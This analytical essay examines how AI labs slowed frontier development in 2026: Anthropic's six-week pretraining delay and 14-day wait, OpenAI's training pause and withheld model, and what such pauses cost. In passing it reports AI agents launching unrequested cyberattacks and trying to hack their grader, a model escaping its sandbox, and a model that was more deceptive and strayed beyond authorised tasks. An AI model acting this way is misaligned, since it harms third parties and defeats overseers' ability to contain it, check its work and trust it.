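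Amodei was wrong about the date but right that AI would soon write most of the code at a company like his. OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern was also a target, so the company could work to make it come true. These forecasts and the people who made them are also famous, and journalists are more likely to remember bold forecasts than dull ones.

The staff forecast differs because a cautious answer suited Anthropic. The company polled 16 employees about Opus 4.6 and, as METR explains, relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model posed very little risk of automating research. METR noted that one of the 16 had never directly put the chance below 50%. A lab's incentives don't always favour bold forecasts, because it may want investors to think that automated research is near and safety reviewers to think that its latest model can't do it yet.

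Sceptics have made mistakes too, and a fair comparison would need insiders and outsiders to answer the same questions. Anthropic surveyed both its staff and the public about the same eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, so in 2030 it will be possible to check which group came closer.

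## What labs have done when slowing down was costly

If large contracts lock labs into racing towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), labs should rarely slow down, and any delay should be short or require them to give up little. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and withheld a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic put off training its next one. So delays weren't rare. It is harder to tell how much the labs gave up, because a lab can stop one activity while continuing another that matters more.

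### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that labs had to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

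Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. He left limits on the speed of progress to agreements between labs in democratic countries, and eventually between governments. Such agreements would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

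Anthropic had gone further by 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had postponed the first stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

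*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model until January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable.

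These measures don't all slow RSI. Pausing releases costs Anthropic sales, but its researchers can still use the unreleased models. If customers get chips first and research gets the rest, as Amodei has described, a pause on releases could leave more chips for research. Moving senior researchers to safety work is more likely to slow RSI, because the company can't quickly replace them.

The training delay may also be smaller than it sounds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if that were so. The outside evaluators could also check, if Anthropic let them publish what they found. The company didn't cut its orders for compute. Its signed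 commitments grew by $5.5 billion between two filings in November, the month when pretraining should have started.

### Two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they discover before then.

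A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the new model would make research 6% faster. Six weeks without it would then set the lab back by a little over two days, because research would continue at its existing speed. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set the lab back by three weeks. A six-week delay will therefore set a lab back further in future if models contribute more to research.

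If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait, it will have a larger effect than the training delay, because it applies to every new frontier model and the lost time accumulates. Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, on all frontier labs. The table gives Lifland's estimates for both waits. It also gives estimates for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

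| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that even the longer wait has a limited effect because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait would add about a tenth of a year.

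The AI Futures Project wants labs to pause AI research altogether while governments negotiate, so it has a reason to stress how little the training delay achieves. But Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and worth practising. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

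### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI is a better test of whether financial commitments discourage labs from slowing down, because it depends more on new investors. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

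In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months beyond the planned release.

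OpenAI gave up sales by withholding GPT-6.1 while it was preparing to list its shares. We would not expect that from a company that put its next payment above everything else. But a deceptive model could also have driven away business customers, so commercial caution might have led to the same decision. Researchers can also still learn from a model that is withheld from customers. The August pause is more relevant to recursive self-improvement because it affected training itself.

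Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman as saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Altman had recently told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute. This was less than a month after the news of its training pause, and any chips the pause had freed could have served those customers.

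### What a pause costs

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab pays for its chips whether or not it pauses, so a pause doesn't increase what it owes. But the lab may lose sales because its next model comes out late. It can make up some of the lost revenue by using its research chips to serve customers, if customers are waiting for capacity.

Suppose a lab spends $26 billion a year on research chips, or $500 million a week, slightly less than Anthropic was probably spending by the autumn of 2026. The lab stops all research for six weeks, which frees $3 billion worth of compute. Each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in $3, and releasing the next model six weeks late costs the lab $4 billion in sales.

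| Share of freed chips that customers want | Extra sales | Sales lost to the late model | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |
| One-third | $3 billion | −$4 billion | −$1 billion |
| Two-thirds | $6 billion | −$4 billion | +$2 billion |
| All | $9 billion | −$4 billion | +$5 billion |

The lab breaks even if customers want about 44% of the freed chips. With enough unmet demand, a pause raises revenue in the short run.

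The full cost of pausing must be higher than that, or labs with customers waiting would already have moved their chips out of research. Anthropic protected its research compute during a shortage, evidently because it expected research to be worth more in the long run than serving more customers. The greater danger for a lab that pauses alone is that its customers switch to a rival's better model and don't come back.

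This danger grows with the length of the pause. Because models lose their value quickly, a lab that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would have little to sell, even if it had freed many chips. It would still owe minimum payments to its cloud suppliers. Anthropic could cut its costs in a long pause by leaving its SpaceX deal, but the deal requires 90 days' notice, so leaving would save nothing in a six-week pause. Capital commitments therefore add little to the cost of a short pause, but they could make a long one ruinous for a lab that stopped alone.

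Anthropic's actual delay was much cheaper than the pause in the example because training a single model usually takes only a small part of the company's research compute. The next model may need a larger share, but researchers can use those chips for experiments until January.

A forced interruption earlier in the year also did Anthropic little visible harm. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June. The company's revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

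Shareholders did not seem to mind the training delay either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Parekh notes they had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. A single day's price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to other news or may have expected the delay to cost almost nothing.

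The timing also made the announcement safer. It came less than two weeks after the shares began trading on 19 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had already collected its $81 billion, so buyers' reactions to the delay could not affect the sale.

### Slowing down only if rivals do

Lab leaders and employees mostly want everyone to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees that now has 1,386 signatures, called for an international effort to make that possible. According to one comment published with the statement, pacing would work only if countries did it together. OpenAI responded, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

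In September, within a day of Amodei's first essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed his call to slow down, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait at least four times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter to him. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence, because Amodei risks little by supporting a law that may never pass.

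The labs' condition that rivals slow down too fits fear of competition better than fear of the bills. An agreement to slow down together would stop customers from leaving for a rival's newer model. It wouldn't help much with the bills, because each lab would still owe the same amount, and they would all offer their freed chips to customers at once, which would push down prices. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's prospectus also cites rivals as the reason for automating research.

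Google has less need for outside money, but it was also pressing ahead. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Competition and bills aren't entirely separate, though, since a lab with large bills may lose more by coming second. The influence of those bills would be hard to detect in what executives say, because they would sincerely describe the problem as competition.

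One argument for the condition has nothing to do with money. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic developed powerful AI quickly, but only 60% of the time if a rival did. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. Now suppose that slowing down would raise Anthropic's 80% to 90% as long as it stayed ahead. Slowing down would be worthwhile if it carried less than a one-in-three chance of losing the lead to the rival. On these numbers, a careful lab would accept a short delay but not a long one, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

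The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic would be safer than its rivals. Leaders of every lab can believe this about their own company, and the belief is useful to anyone who wants to keep developing AI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also argues that by trying to lead on both capability and safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race on both.

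OpenAI sees competition as a benefit as well as an obstacle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

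A proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki would test the labs' willingness to slow down much harder than a delay of a few weeks. He suggests that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A lab could have to wait for months with payments falling due, without knowing when it could proceed.

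Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record of loss over time, which labs rarely share. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect later training, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models better at AI research.
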